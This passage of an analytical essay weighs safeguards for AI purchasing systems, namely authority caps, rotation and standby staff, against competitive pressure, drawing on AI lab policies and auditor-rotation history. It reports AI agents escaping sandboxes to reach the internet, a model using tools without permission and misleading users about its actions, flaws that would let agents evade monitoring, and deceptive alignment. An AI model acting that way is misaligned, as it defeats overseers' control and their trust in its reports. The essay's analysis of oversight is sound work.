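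A simple calculation shows how far a cap should rise. Let r be the cost of having a person review an order, including the delay. Let p be the chance that the order is a serious mistake that wastes all the money spent, and q the chance that the reviewer catches such a mistake. Reviewing an order worth V saves p × q × V on average, so a review pays for itself only when the order is worth more than

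V = r / (p × q)

Suppose a review costs $40, one order in 100 is a serious mistake, and the reviewer catches 80 per cent of these mistakes. The cap should then be $40 / (0.01 × 0.8), or $5,000. If the system improves to one serious mistake in 1,000 orders, the cap should rise to $50,000. Keeping it at $5,000 would waste reviewers' time and give them more reason to approve orders by habit.

The company also needs enough evidence that the system has improved. It would need about 3,000 consecutive orders without a serious mistake to show with 95 per cent confidence that such mistakes affect no more than one order in 1,000. At 60 orders a day, that would take 50 working days. But those orders would all be worth less than $5,000, so they would be weak evidence of how the system would handle a $50,000 contract with a supplier it has never used. A careful company would therefore raise the cap in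 steps and have people check a sample of orders at each step.

Average accuracy is also a poor guide to how far a company can rely on an AI system. The Berkman Klein Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, describes a paper co-written by Kapoor and Narayanan that proposes measuring the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. A purchasing system might do well on average and still handle the same order differently on different days. Until it handles orders consistently, a high average score is a weak reason to raise the cap on its authority.

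Earned caps also conflict with rotation. If the manufacturer replaces its system every year and each new one must complete 3,000 orders under the lower cap, the manufacturer operates under that cap for about a fifth of its working days. It could avoid this by giving each new system the old one's cap, but that cap would then be based on another system's record.

The formula has a weakness that matters for competitive erosion. A cap of $50,000 is correct if the system has become ten times more reliable. But the formula gives the same cap if the system is no better and the reviewer has become ten times worse at catching mistakes, with q down from 80 to 8 per cent. In that case the company would be relaxing the safeguard because it had already stopped catching most mistakes. Someone who saw only the new cap could not tell which had happened. To find out, the company could slip faulty orders into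 the queue and count how many the reviewers catch.

The calculation also covers only ordinary mistakes. A low error rate is weak evidence about whether a system should be free to approve new suppliers or widen its own permissions, so the manufacturer could sensibly raise the spending limit tenfold and leave the rules on suppliers and permissions unchanged.

### OpenAI's pause and the model it withheld

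Recent events at OpenAI offer the best evidence that a company facing intense competition will accept delays to keep AI systems within limits. In September 2026, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI, which had been reviewing its models' activity since the Hugging Face intrusion in July, paused training of its most capable models for 11 days. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet by exploiting previously unknown software flaws.

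OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, cut off internet access during training, and resumed training on 1 October, only 11 days after the pause began. Outsiders could not fully confirm the repairs. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

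A second decision, OpenAI's withdrawal of its GPT-6.1 Astra launch, may prove more expensive. The model had been planned for October, but *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) reported the withdrawal on 29 September. *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Origo, explains that OpenAI had designed the model to work more independently and to persist when it met obstacles. In tests, this persistence sometimes went too far, and the model tried to use a tool or service without proper permission. It was also more likely to mislead users about what it had done. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's work on safety systems, said the model fell short of the company's standard for staying within its authorised limits. OpenAI may still use the underlying model as a basis for further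 training.

Neither episode ended with a return to the old arrangements. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted on 18 November, still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company was holding back. OpenAI also said it now requires a safety review before a model moves to each new stage, from research to internal use to public release, and that its new requirements slow releases.

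These decisions are evidence against the prediction that competition makes such restraint impossible. The decision to withhold a model is the stronger evidence, because OpenAI acted on its own tests before any customer had used the model. It also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that poor control is bad for business, since few companies would want an agent that exceeds its permissions and then misreports what it did. But the evidence comes mostly from OpenAI's own statements and covers only a few months. OpenAI was also restricting models it builds itself, whereas the manufacturer would be limiting a system it has come to rely on. The restrictions resemble authority caps, and they provide no evidence about whether companies will rotate working systems or keep standby staff.

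### Influence that looks like good service

OpenAI's problems were easy to recognise. A model reached the internet when it should not have, or failed a test of whether it stayed within its permissions, and the July intrusion had harmed another company. Visible failures can also lead companies to restore human staff, as some have done by rehiring after AI layoffs. But a purchasing system may gradually become irreplaceable without any visible failure. Orders arrive on time, suppliers stop complaining, and the directors conclude that the system deserves more responsibility.

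The cost may be large and still go unnoticed. Suppose the manufacturer buys $200 million of goods a year and pays 2 per cent too much because its system favours suppliers whose software works only with its own. It loses $4 million a year, twenty times what it pays its two standby buyers. But no individual order looks wrong, and once the buyers have left, nobody collects the rival quotations that would reveal the difference. In this respect the purchasing system is more like social media than self-driving cars.

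To keep the safeguards that are worth their cost, organisations need to know what each one is worth, and often they learn this from the safeguard itself. In the same example, standby buyers who regularly place real orders would soon learn that other suppliers charge less, and switching to a replacement system might reveal this too. A company that drops both safeguards can see how much it saves, but it loses its best chance of learning whether it is overpaying suppliers. It could keep some of that information for less money by hiring an outside buyer for a week each year to price a sample of orders, but it would have to think of doing so while everything seemed to be going well.

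A good record is even less reassuring if a system might behave well in order to gain trust. In what AI researchers call deceptive alignment, a system appears to share its overseers' aims until it has enough power to pursue its own. Suppose that before a trial, the manufacturer thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that a system is reliable, a 28 per cent chance that it is careless, and a 2 per cent chance that it is behaving well only to win trust. A trial of 3,000 orders will almost certainly expose a careless system that gets one order in 200 seriously wrong, but the other two kinds will pass. After a clean trial, the chance that the system is reliable rises to about 97 per cent, but the chance that it is deceptive also rises, to nearly 3 per cent, and a longer trial would not reduce it.

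Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading AI models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but they consider it an engineering problem that developers can manage by examining a model's internal workings, using other AI systems to detect deception, and adding defences outside the model. Tests caught GPT-6.1 Astra misreporting its actions, which gives this view some support, but they cannot show how many subtler deceptions they would miss. The manufacturer is in a weaker position than OpenAI. If it rents its purchasing system, it has to rely on the supplier to examine the model's internal workings, and the supplier can charge more when customers find it hard to switch.

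## The case that only outside commitments will hold

Suppose the manufacturer's directors understand all of this and sincerely promise to keep rotation, authority caps and fallback staffing. Some people would still expect the promise to fail, because the directors will face a different choice on the day they have to keep it. These people would trust only a commitment controlled by someone other than the directors, such as a law or a contract.

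### Why a sincere promise can fail

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the difficulty, now known as time inconsistency, in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A plan can be the best available when somebody makes it and stop being the best later, even if nothing unexpected has happened. One of their examples is a government that wants no houses on a flood plain. It could announce that it will never build flood defences there, but people know that once the houses exist, the government will prefer to protect them. So they build the houses, and the government builds the defences. A law against building there would have avoided both expenses.

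Rotation can fail in the same way. Suppose that replacing the purchasing system each year is worth $1 million to the manufacturer. The replacement costs $300,000 if department heads have kept their records in a common format and $2 million if they haven't. The department heads would rather spend their time on other work, and they can predict that the directors will postpone a $2 million replacement. They therefore leave the records as they are, and each year the directors sensibly postpone because replacing the system would cost more than it is worth. If nobody could grant a postponement, the department heads would prepare the records and the company would gain $700,000.

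Rivals create a second version of the problem. In the two-firm example, both firms have reason to promise restraint, but each gains 11 by breaking its promise, whatever the other does. Firm A's directors might keep their promise as long as B does, then break it once B has, since they can blame B and point out that their own restraint no longer protects the industry from B's failures.

Thomas Schelling studied how people can make such promises believable in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He imagined a kidnapper who would like to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim gladly promises silence, but will have no reason to keep quiet once free. Schelling's solution is for the victim to confess to something shameful, or do something shameful in front of the kidnapper, who could then expose him if he talked. The promise becomes credible because the victim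 has given someone else the power to hurt him. The manufacturer could do the same by giving its largest customer the right to cancel its contract if the company ever dismisses its standby buyers.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In AI, the main example of a company loosening its own limits concerns developing models, not delegating authority to them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy listed levels of dangerous capability and the protections each level required, such as defences against model theft. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the necessary protections in place before reaching the next level. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

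Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic kept its existing protections but turned the most demanding future ones into recommendations for the whole industry, which it would not commit to following alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

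Anthropic (2026) described three difficulties with the old policy in its announcement. Its tests could no longer show that a model's biological risks were low, but they also could not show that the risks were high, which weakened the case for action by others. The political climate had turned against regulation. And the strictest protections might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

Part of the pledge survives in conditional form. Anthropic still promises to delay development as needed in the two situations where delay would lose it the least business: when it has a clear lead, and when it has strong evidence that every leading competitor has strong protections. The first promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes its lead is significant.

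Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a more favourable account in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He says he mainly wanted to correct design flaws. Under the old policy, Anthropic could have been forced to pause alone if it found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, and he felt this put the company under enormous pressure to find that the model had not. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure. He also argues that rigid promises about a fast-changing technology can bind a company to measures that turn out to do little for safety.

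Karnofsky denies that AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma, the kind of trap in the two-firm example. He thinks some companies just behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. Firm B would do the same, so his disagreement matters only if those companies would not want restraint even when everyone else accepted it. They would then oppose a shared rule as well as break a voluntary one, and someone would have to impose the shared rule on them.

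Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, were at first rather negative about the change. The public pledge had made releasing a model without adequate protections more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, and they feared other companies would copy the retreat but not the new risk reports that came with it. They also argued that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. They became more positive because they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company was unlikely to keep. The promise had always had an escape clause, which Anthropic had widened before. The first version allowed looser limits only in an extreme emergency, but the second allowed them whenever a rival was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections.

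The episode supports the view that a company will not keep a promise alone if doing so would lose it business, though Anthropic acted on a prediction about its rivals rather than on business it had already lost. It also shows that a self-imposed rule can work when it demands a lot of effort but does not put the company far behind its rivals. Karnofsky credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, which took work from many parts of the company. But he does not believe such a policy will make any leading AI company slow down significantly on its own. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September 2026 is only a weak counterexample, since it was short and followed a security failure.

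### Companies that ask for limits on themselves

If AI companies face a collective problem, some of them should want an outsider to solve it, and several said so in 2026. In June, Anthropic stated that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, according to an article in Lawfare. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. In the text, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they describe every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape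 the wording, according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026).

Anthropic's chief executive went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, and that a commercial race to the bottom could make the risks worse. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan. First, each company would give outside evaluators permanent access, much like that of employees, so they could check whether it followed its own rules. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, governments would seek a global arrangement. Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles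 for legislation.

These appeals concern the speed of AI development, not limits on how much authority an ordinary company may delegate. They are still good evidence that people inside competing firms recognise the trap competition creates, but weaker evidence that the firms would accept a way out. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that competition rewards bad outcomes but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower one. A leader may gain from an agreement that holds every firm in its current position. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) also reports a complaint by Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember, that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

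Anthropic's conditional promise would be enough in some kinds of race. In the race experiments described earlier, each company did best by copying its rival when the risk was in a middle range. Companies in that position need only a reliable way to see what the others are doing, and permanent evaluators might provide it. In the two-firm example, however, A gains 11 by dropping its safeguards even if it knows for certain that B has kept its own, so a penalty is needed as well as information.

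Private agreements also have a legal problem. The Lawfare article argues that uncertainty about competition law discourages AI companies from cooperating on safety, and Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. Yet in September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked the companies to coordinate among themselves. In a letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), they wrote that coordinated efforts to slow development are likely the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

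### What would change each firm's choice

An outside party can change the two-firm example by making it more expensive to drop the safeguards. With the earlier symbols for the cost of the safeguards (c), the business taken (t) and the expected harm (h), a fine F deters a firm if the chance of detection, d, is high enough:

d × F > c + t − h

In the example, the right-hand side is 5 + 10 − 4 = 11. If an inspector detects one violation in four, the fine has to exceed 44.

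Larger fines cannot always make up for poor inspection. When both firms have dropped their safeguards, each earns only 42, so a fine of 44 would exceed a year's earnings. If a court can collect no more than 42, either firm does better by restoring its safeguards only when the chance of detection is above 26 per cent. A fixed fine can also become too small as AI systems improve. A fine of 48, which carries an expected penalty of 12, is enough at first. But if better systems raise the cost of the safeguards from 5 to 7, a firm gains 13 by dropping them, and the fine no longer deters it.

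A large buyer could get the same result by offering each firm more than 11 to keep its safeguards. This usually costs more than a fine, because the buyer must pay every compliant firm every year, while a fine that works is never paid. The buyer could avoid that expense by refusing to deal with firms that lack the safeguards, if its business is worth more than 11 to each of them. Either way, it must be able to tell which firms comply.

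The same company can oppose or defend a rule depending on whether its rival has to obey it. Suppose B is a foreign firm exempt from the rule. B drops its safeguards, and A, which has to keep its own, earns 31. Without the rule, both firms would drop their safeguards and A would earn 42, so A has reason to spend up to 11 a year lobbying for repeal. If the rule covers both firms, repeal would lower A's earnings from 45 to 42, so A would pay up to 3 a year to keep it.

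Even a defender of the rule would like an exemption, because it would raise its earnings from 45 to 56. If A obtains one, B's earnings fall to 31, but B can raise them to 42 by obtaining the same exemption. Each then earns 42 instead of 45, although the rule is still in force.

### Four tests of a commitment device

To hold, an outside commitment has to cover the rivals that could take a careful firm's business. Outsiders have to be able to see whether each firm complies. The expected penalty has to exceed what a firm gains by breaking the rule, and repeal has to be difficult enough that nobody repeals the rule as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

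Anthropic's original pledge did poorly on all four. It covered one company, which judged for itself whether its models had crossed a threshold. The penalty for breaking it was mostly embarrassment, and the board could change the policy after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company. A later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and July 2026 in its change log. Those revisions may have been improvements, but they show how easily a company can rewrite its own rules.

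*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes moving towards stronger arrangements in stages. A company would first publish who has the power to stop an AI system and whether anyone has ever used or tested that power. Later, a contract would give an outsider that power, and a law would make the arrangement permanent. One company can take the first step alone because publishing does not require it to slow down, but publication passes only the test of observability. Outside evaluators with permanent access would have the same weakness if they could criticise a company but not stop it.

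Fallback staffing may be the easiest of the three safeguards to secure. The manufacturer saves only $200,000 a year by dismissing its two standby buyers, so a fine above $400,000 would be enough to deter this if an inspector caught half of all violations. Covering every foreign rival also matters less, because the expense is too small to lose the manufacturer many customers. An inspector can quickly count the buyers but can learn whether they are any good only by watching them run purchasing with the AI system switched off. Rosenbacke and colleagues make this point about the authority to stop a system, which they call "a claim, not a fact" until somebody has used or tested it. The rule also needs protection against temporary suspension, because if the government suspends it for a year and the buyers find other jobs, restoring it will not bring them back.

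Coverage is the hardest test for authority caps, because a rival that doesn't wait for signatures can win orders the same day. Part of compliance is easy to observe, since the software around the AI system can record every order and approval, and an inspector can calculate how much spending still falls under the cap. But these records would not show whether approvers actually check what they sign, so the inspector would also have to test them by planting faulty orders.

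Making a law hard to repeal creates a further problem for caps, because a good cap should rise as the system becomes more reliable. A law that fixed the cap at $5,000 for ten years would waste money and give companies a fair argument for abolishing it. The law could instead fix the method for setting the cap and let the amount change with the evidence. This would answer part of Karnofsky's objection to rigid promises, though companies would then have a reason to exaggerate how reliable their systems are.

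Rotation is the hardest safeguard to define, because a company could claim that a new version of the same model, with the old database, is a replacement. In most months a company gains nothing by breaking the rule, but when the replacement falls due, it can save the whole cost of the change, so a fine based on the average month would be far too small. If the company's own directors can grant postponements, they can in effect repeal the rule by granting one every year, so the power to postpone would have to belong to somebody outside the company.

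### When the outsider needs watching too

Companies can use their money and expertise to shape the rules meant to bind them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry's campaign, which influenced government policy and public attitudes for decades. They add that the prospect of future profits already gives companies building AI a reason to oppose some regulation. This influence can also produce a strict rule that suits the largest firms. If every company that delegates purchasing needed an annual inspection costing $300,000, the manufacturer could afford it, but a competitor a tenth of its size might have to close. The rule would then pass the first test partly because it had fewer rivals left to cover.

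Stronger penalties can also encourage firms to comply only in appearance. If a regulator raises the fine in the two-firm example from 48 to 60, the expected penalty at a detection rate of 25 per cent rises from 12 to 15. But if the larger fine leads firms to hide violations better and the detection rate falls to 15 per cent, the expected penalty is only 9, less than the 11 a firm gains. Karnofsky saw a related danger inside Anthropic, where people who consider a requirement unreasonable may work hard to satisfy its wording while ignoring its purpose. The pressure he described over capability thresholds came from a rule that carried no outside fine. A rule is more likely to survive this pressure if the person who judges a company's compliance doesn't work for the company.

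Kulveit and colleagues raise a deeper objection, which they call shifting the burden. Suppose AI replaces most human workers, and the state taxes the profits to support everyone who has lost a job. This corrects a failure of the economy, but citizens lose economic influence over the state. It no longer depends on their work and taxes, so it has less reason to listen to them. The state also gains economic influence over citizens, because they now depend on it for their income. It remains under its own pressure to hand decisions to AI.

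The objection is stronger against a state that supports the whole population than against one that inspects purchasing departments. A rule requiring fallback staff would give the government little control over people's incomes, and would keep some people in work that companies need. But the inspectors could come to depend on AI themselves. An agency examining the order records of ten thousand companies will want to use an AI system to read them. If it lets its experienced inspectors go, it may eventually be unable to tell whether the system is missing violations. The agency would then need its own authority caps, rotation and fallback staff, with a legislature or court to make sure it kept them.

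Spreading the work among several outsiders would reduce this danger. The manufacturer's customers could require an annual test of its standby buyers, its insurer could charge more if the buyers failed, and a public agency could check a sample of the tests. A mistake by one of these outsiders would then not release the manufacturer from every commitment. But customers and insurers have rivals too, and an insurer that insists on a week without the AI system may lose the manufacturer's business to one that accepts a signed form.

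## What it costs to replace an auditor or an AI system

Rotation is hard to define in law, but governments have tried for half a century to write rotation rules for auditors, the outside accounting firms that listed companies must hire to check their financial statements. Italy began requiring listed companies to change auditors periodically in 1975. Other countries later adopted similar rules, and many of them then dropped them.

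This history shows what can happen to mandatory rotation when the people who pay for it object. But it concerns human professionals, and regulators fear that a company will win over its auditor. The manufacturer's directors have reason to fear the opposite, that the purchasing system will gain power over the company.

### Why regulators make companies change auditors

A company pays its own auditor, so the auditor has a reason to keep the managers happy. Lennox illustrates this in *Auditor tenure and rotation* with an auditor that makes a profit of $10 a year from one client. If the auditor expects to keep the client for ten more years, a quarrel could cost it $100. If it has to leave after five years, it can lose only $50, so it can more easily refuse to approve a dubious figure. Rotation also brings in auditors who do not yet trust the managers and may notice what their predecessors missed.

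But new auditors lack institutional knowledge, so they take longer to understand the business and may overlook errors that an experienced auditor would catch. They also have less reason to learn details that they can't use with other clients. An auditor in its last year may assign its best staff elsewhere, although it may also work harder because a successor will soon examine its work.

Many countries use a cheaper version, in which the accounting firm stays but the partner in charge of the audit changes. The United States has had such a rule since 1978, and shortened the limit from seven years to five after the Enron scandal. Florio (2024), in *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation*, explains that the original rule was meant to protect independence without the high cost of changing firms. The new partner keeps the firm's files on the client, so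 less knowledge is lost. But a colleague is less free to criticise the previous partner's judgement than someone from a rival firm is.

### Why countries dropped the rule

Lennox's survey of national rules lists eleven countries that introduced mandatory rotation of audit firms, in some cases only for banks, and then dropped or suspended it. Austria passed a six-year limit in 2001 and abandoned it in 2004. Costa Rica repealed its rule after one year, then restored it four years later.

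Canada gave two reasons for dropping its auditor rotation rule for banks in 1991. Officials thought the rule cost more than it was worth, and few other developed countries had anything like it. Lennox infers from the second reason that officials were unsure of the first. The second reason could also be a sign of competitive erosion, since Canadian banks were paying for auditor changes that their foreign rivals could avoid. But Lennox cites no evidence that the banks lost business because of the rule, and audits are a small part of a bank's spending.

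Singapore introduced rotation for its local banks in 2002 so that auditors would not value a long relationship above a careful audit. It suspended the rule in 2008 because officials thought changing auditors would be too expensive during the financial crisis. Lennox finds this odd because most audit failures come to light when companies fail, so a crisis is a bad time to relax the rule. The suspension was supposed to be temporary but was still in force in 2012. The manufacturer's directors would also be tempted to suspend rotation whenever a scheduled replacement fell in a difficult month.

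In 1988 Spain passed a nine-year limit on how long a company could keep the same auditor, counted from that year. It repealed the limit in 1995, two years before the first compulsory changes were due. An official at the Spanish stock market regulator later said that the rule had achieved its main aim, more competition among auditors, and that companies had spent more on training new audit teams. That spending cannot have resulted from compulsory changes, because none had yet been required.

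Each of these rules was mandatory for the companies it covered until a government ended it. None ended because careful companies lost customers to careless ones, as happens in the two-firm example. The audit evidence is therefore more useful for judging how long commitments imposed from outside last than what competing firms would do if left alone. On the latter, Lennox notes only that companies seldom change auditors voluntarily, partly because changing is expensive.

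### How Spain became an example of failure

In *Mandatory audit firm rotation in Spain*, Carrera, Gómez-Aguilar and colleagues (2007) reconstructed the history of Spain's rotation rule from parliamentary hearings, newspapers and the audit profession's documents. They found that nobody ever enforced the rule, and that the politicians who repealed it made no evident use of Spanish auditing experience.

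Accounting bodies nevertheless used Spain as proof that rotation fails in practice. Carrera and colleagues quote Barry Melancon, the head of the American Institute of CPAs, who told a House committee in 2002 that Greece and Spain had dropped rotation after concluding that it did not achieve its goals. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers cited Spain's repeal in the same year and called rotation a bad idea. At the time, Spanish politicians were considering bringing the rule back.

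The profession was no more careful with research. A 2002 report by the English accountants' institute cited two academic studies as evidence that rotation raised costs and lowered quality. One was a mathematical model of Spain that used no data from Spanish audits. The other was an Italian survey in which 69 per cent of managers approved of the rotation rule and 14 per cent viewed it negatively. Most of the people interviewed thought that the cost of changing auditors had stayed the same or fallen. The Italian researchers doubted that rotation solved the problem of independence, which gave the institute some support, but its report left out most of their findings.

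The United States never adopted a rule requiring rotation. In 2011, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors there, asked for comments on the idea. It received 684 letters, most of them opposed, and never formally proposed a rule. On 8 July 2013, the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 for a bill to stop the board from ever requiring rotation. ProPublica's *House Vote 306* shows that 110 Democrats voted for the bill and that all 62 opponents were Democrats. Robert Hurt, who sponsored the bill, warned in the debate of serious harm to businesses, investors and consumers, according to the Congressional Record (2013). The House vote alone did not change the law, and the Journal of Accountancy reported that the Senate had not taken up the matter.

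Melancon, still head of the American Institute of CPAs, described the vote in AICPA's *American Institute of CPAs applauds House passage* as a clear message to American and European regulators to end the debate. He also said there was no evidence that rotation would improve audits. Nobody had tried rotation in the United States, so evidence from there would have been hard to find.

### Extra work and lost clients

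Accounting firms had an obvious interest in opposing rotation, but their complaints could still be valid. When a firm has to give up a client, it loses the profit to another firm. This explains much of the lobbying, but the economy loses nothing from the transfer. The economy does lose the extra hours that the new firm spends learning the business and the time that the client's managers spend choosing a new firm and answering its questions. It also suffers from the errors that the new firm misses while it is still learning.

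Researchers have tried to measure the extra work and the effect on audits. Lennox's review gives the direction of their results but not the size.

| Country | What researchers examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Audit hours and fees for 12,463 company-years, 2000–2007 | More hours and higher fees in a new firm's first year; mixed results on quality |
| Italy | Audit hours, fees and accounts, 2006–2009 | More hours but no higher fees in the first year; some signs of weaker accounts for three years |
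| Brazil, South Korea and Italy | Company accounts before and after the rule began (Brazil and South Korea), and around each forced change | Better accounts once the rule existed, but weaker ones in the years next to a change |
| Spain | Warnings that a troubled company might fail, 1991–1994 and 1995–2000 | No detectable effect from repealing the rule |
| Taiwan | Company accounts after a change of partner | Mostly no detectable difference |
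| China | Corrections that auditors required, around a change of partner | More corrections in the old partner's last year and the new partner's first |

The South Korean researchers apparently did not allow for a general rise in fees during 2006 and 2007, so rotation may not explain all of the increase they found. In Italy the new firms worked longer for the same money, which suggests they covered the cost of their own learning to win a client they could keep for up to nine years. An AI supplier might likewise absorb some of the switching cost to win a customer, but would have less reason to if it knew it would be replaced after twelve months.

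The results from Brazil, South Korea and Italy suggest that limiting every auditor's stay may encourage independence in all years, while knowledge is lost mainly around each change. If so, rotating auditors too often would increase the loss of knowledge without making them much more independent.

The Chinese study, which Lennox co-wrote, measures audit quality most directly. Since 2006, China's Ministry of Finance has required audit firms to report their listed clients' pre-audit profits. A difference from the published figure means the auditor found something wrong and made the company correct it. Partners must hand over their clients after five years, and corrections increase just before and just after the handover. Lennox and his co-authors think that departing partners fix problems before a colleague sees their work, and that new partners find what the old ones missed.

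This happened even though the new partner inherited all the files. That is encouraging for AI rotation, because it suggests a successor can inherit a record and still find mistakes in it. But a departing partner corrects errors partly to avoid embarrassment. An AI system that expected its successor to inspect its work might also correct its errors, or it might make them harder to find if it had aims of its own.

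Florio's review of 128 studies published between 2000 and 2022 finds that favourable and unfavourable results were roughly balanced until 2015, with slightly more favourable ones since. Results still vary with the country, the method and the kind of rotation. The effects are hard to measure partly because governments usually impose rotation on all listed companies at once, which leaves researchers with no other companies to compare them to. Lennox therefore recommends imposing rotation on only some companies at first. The manufacturer could do this more easily than a government, by rotating the AI systems in half of its departments for two years.

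### A European rule that lasted

The European Union left the rotation of audit firms to its member states until 2014, when it adopted a common requirement that took effect in June 2016. Banks, insurers and listed companies may keep an audit firm for ten years, after which the firm may not audit them again for at least four years. Countries that had tried and abandoned rotation, including Spain, had to bring it back.

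The regulation also lets each country allow auditors to stay longer. Accountancy Europe's *Mandatory rotation of auditors* (2022) explains that a company can keep its auditor for up to 20 years if it invites competing bids after the first ten, or 24 if it appoints two firms to audit it jointly. Of the 30 European countries surveyed, 18 allowed an extension after competing bids and 10 allowed one for joint audits. These and other national choices produced 13 different sets of rules.

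A company that invites bids and reappoints the same firm may therefore keep it for 20 years before it has to change, more than twice as long as Spain's old law allowed. The regulation included these extensions from the start, so they are not evidence that pressure weakened it later, though they may have made it acceptable. Inviting bids keeps some of the benefit of rotation, because the company learns what other firms would charge, but a new auditor examines the accounts only if another firm wins.

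Accountancy Europe, which represents the profession, objected that 13 sets of rules raise costs for international companies. It proposed allowing ten-year extensions in every country for both competing bids and joint audits. The complaint about complexity is reasonable, but a uniform ten-year limit could also have addressed it. Accountancy Europe's proposal would instead let audit firms stay longer in countries that allowed no extension.

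The EU's recent effort to reduce the burden of regulation has so far left the ten-year limit in place. In September 2025, the EU's financial services commissioner said that the 2014 reform had brought real improvements and that she saw no compelling case for far-reaching changes to the audit rules (Albuquerque, *Closing keynote speech by Commissioner Albuquerque*, 2025). The Commission planned to look only at how countries supervise auditors. It held a consultation on this in April 2026 (Forvis Mazars, *Audit supervision*), and a proposal is expected in the first quarter of 2027 (ECO, *Iniciativa de Bruxelas para reformar supervisão das auditoras europeias*, 2026).

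The European rule does better than Canada's on two of the four tests of a commitment device. It covers every member state, so no government can complain that its neighbours are exempt, and no single government can repeal it. This supports the view that outside commitments can hold where national ones fail. But Canada's rule made banks change auditors every two years, and the European rule is much less demanding, so it may have survived as much because it is lenient as because it covers so many countries.

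### What an AI agent loses with its memory

Auditors keep some of their knowledge of a client in files and some in their heads, whereas an AI agent's knowledge of a company is mostly in stored records outside the model. Researchers can therefore measure the value of the agent's knowledge by running the same model with and without those records.

Some of these experiments find a clear benefit. *Real-Time Procedural Learning From Experience for AI Agents* (2025) gave five models access to records of how they had completed similar tasks. On tasks that an agent could complete at least sometimes, its average success rate rose from 74.5 to 79.0 per cent, and the number of steps fell from 25.2 to 20.2. An agent that lost these records would therefore need about a quarter more steps. In *MIRIX-2.0* (2026), an agent using the model GPT-6 Luna succeeded on 76.4 per cent of new tasks with memory and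 69.4 per cent without. But the results varied between runs, with standard deviations as high as 14 percentage points in some tests.

Other experiments find that memory helps little or even does harm. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), Opus and GPT-5.6 Sol gained almost nothing from memory on four research tasks about energy systems. *AdMem* (2026) tested an agent that stored procedures from its past successes. The agent did worse than one with no memory in seven of eight types of task, though the researchers ran each version only once. Evaluating individual steps and discarding unhelpful entries avoided this harm. The content of a system's memory may therefore matter more than the amount.

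These tests probably underestimate what the manufacturer would lose. The agents in *MIRIX-2.0* learned from about 40 practice tasks, whereas the purchasing system has three years of prices, disputes and late deliveries. A new model might find a better way to fill in an order form, but however capable it was, it couldn't know which supplier runs short each August without that history.

An agent's memory can also be useful to a different model. In *Memp* (2025), procedures that GPT-4o had recorded improved the travel planning of Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model from another company. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) moved memories between agents serving two users with very different tasks. The inherited memory gave moderate gains when the new agent could not change it. When the new agent could update it, it did about as well as an agent that built its own memory from scratch. Memory from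 a very different job may therefore save little, but the manufacturer's new system would do the same job as the old one and would probably gain more.

### Moving to a new model

Companies that rent AI models must already replace them from time to time, because suppliers regularly retire old ones. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, examined how public software projects responded. Kim searched 22,555 code changes and identified 5,139 that appeared to concern a model or service that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had retired or planned to retire.

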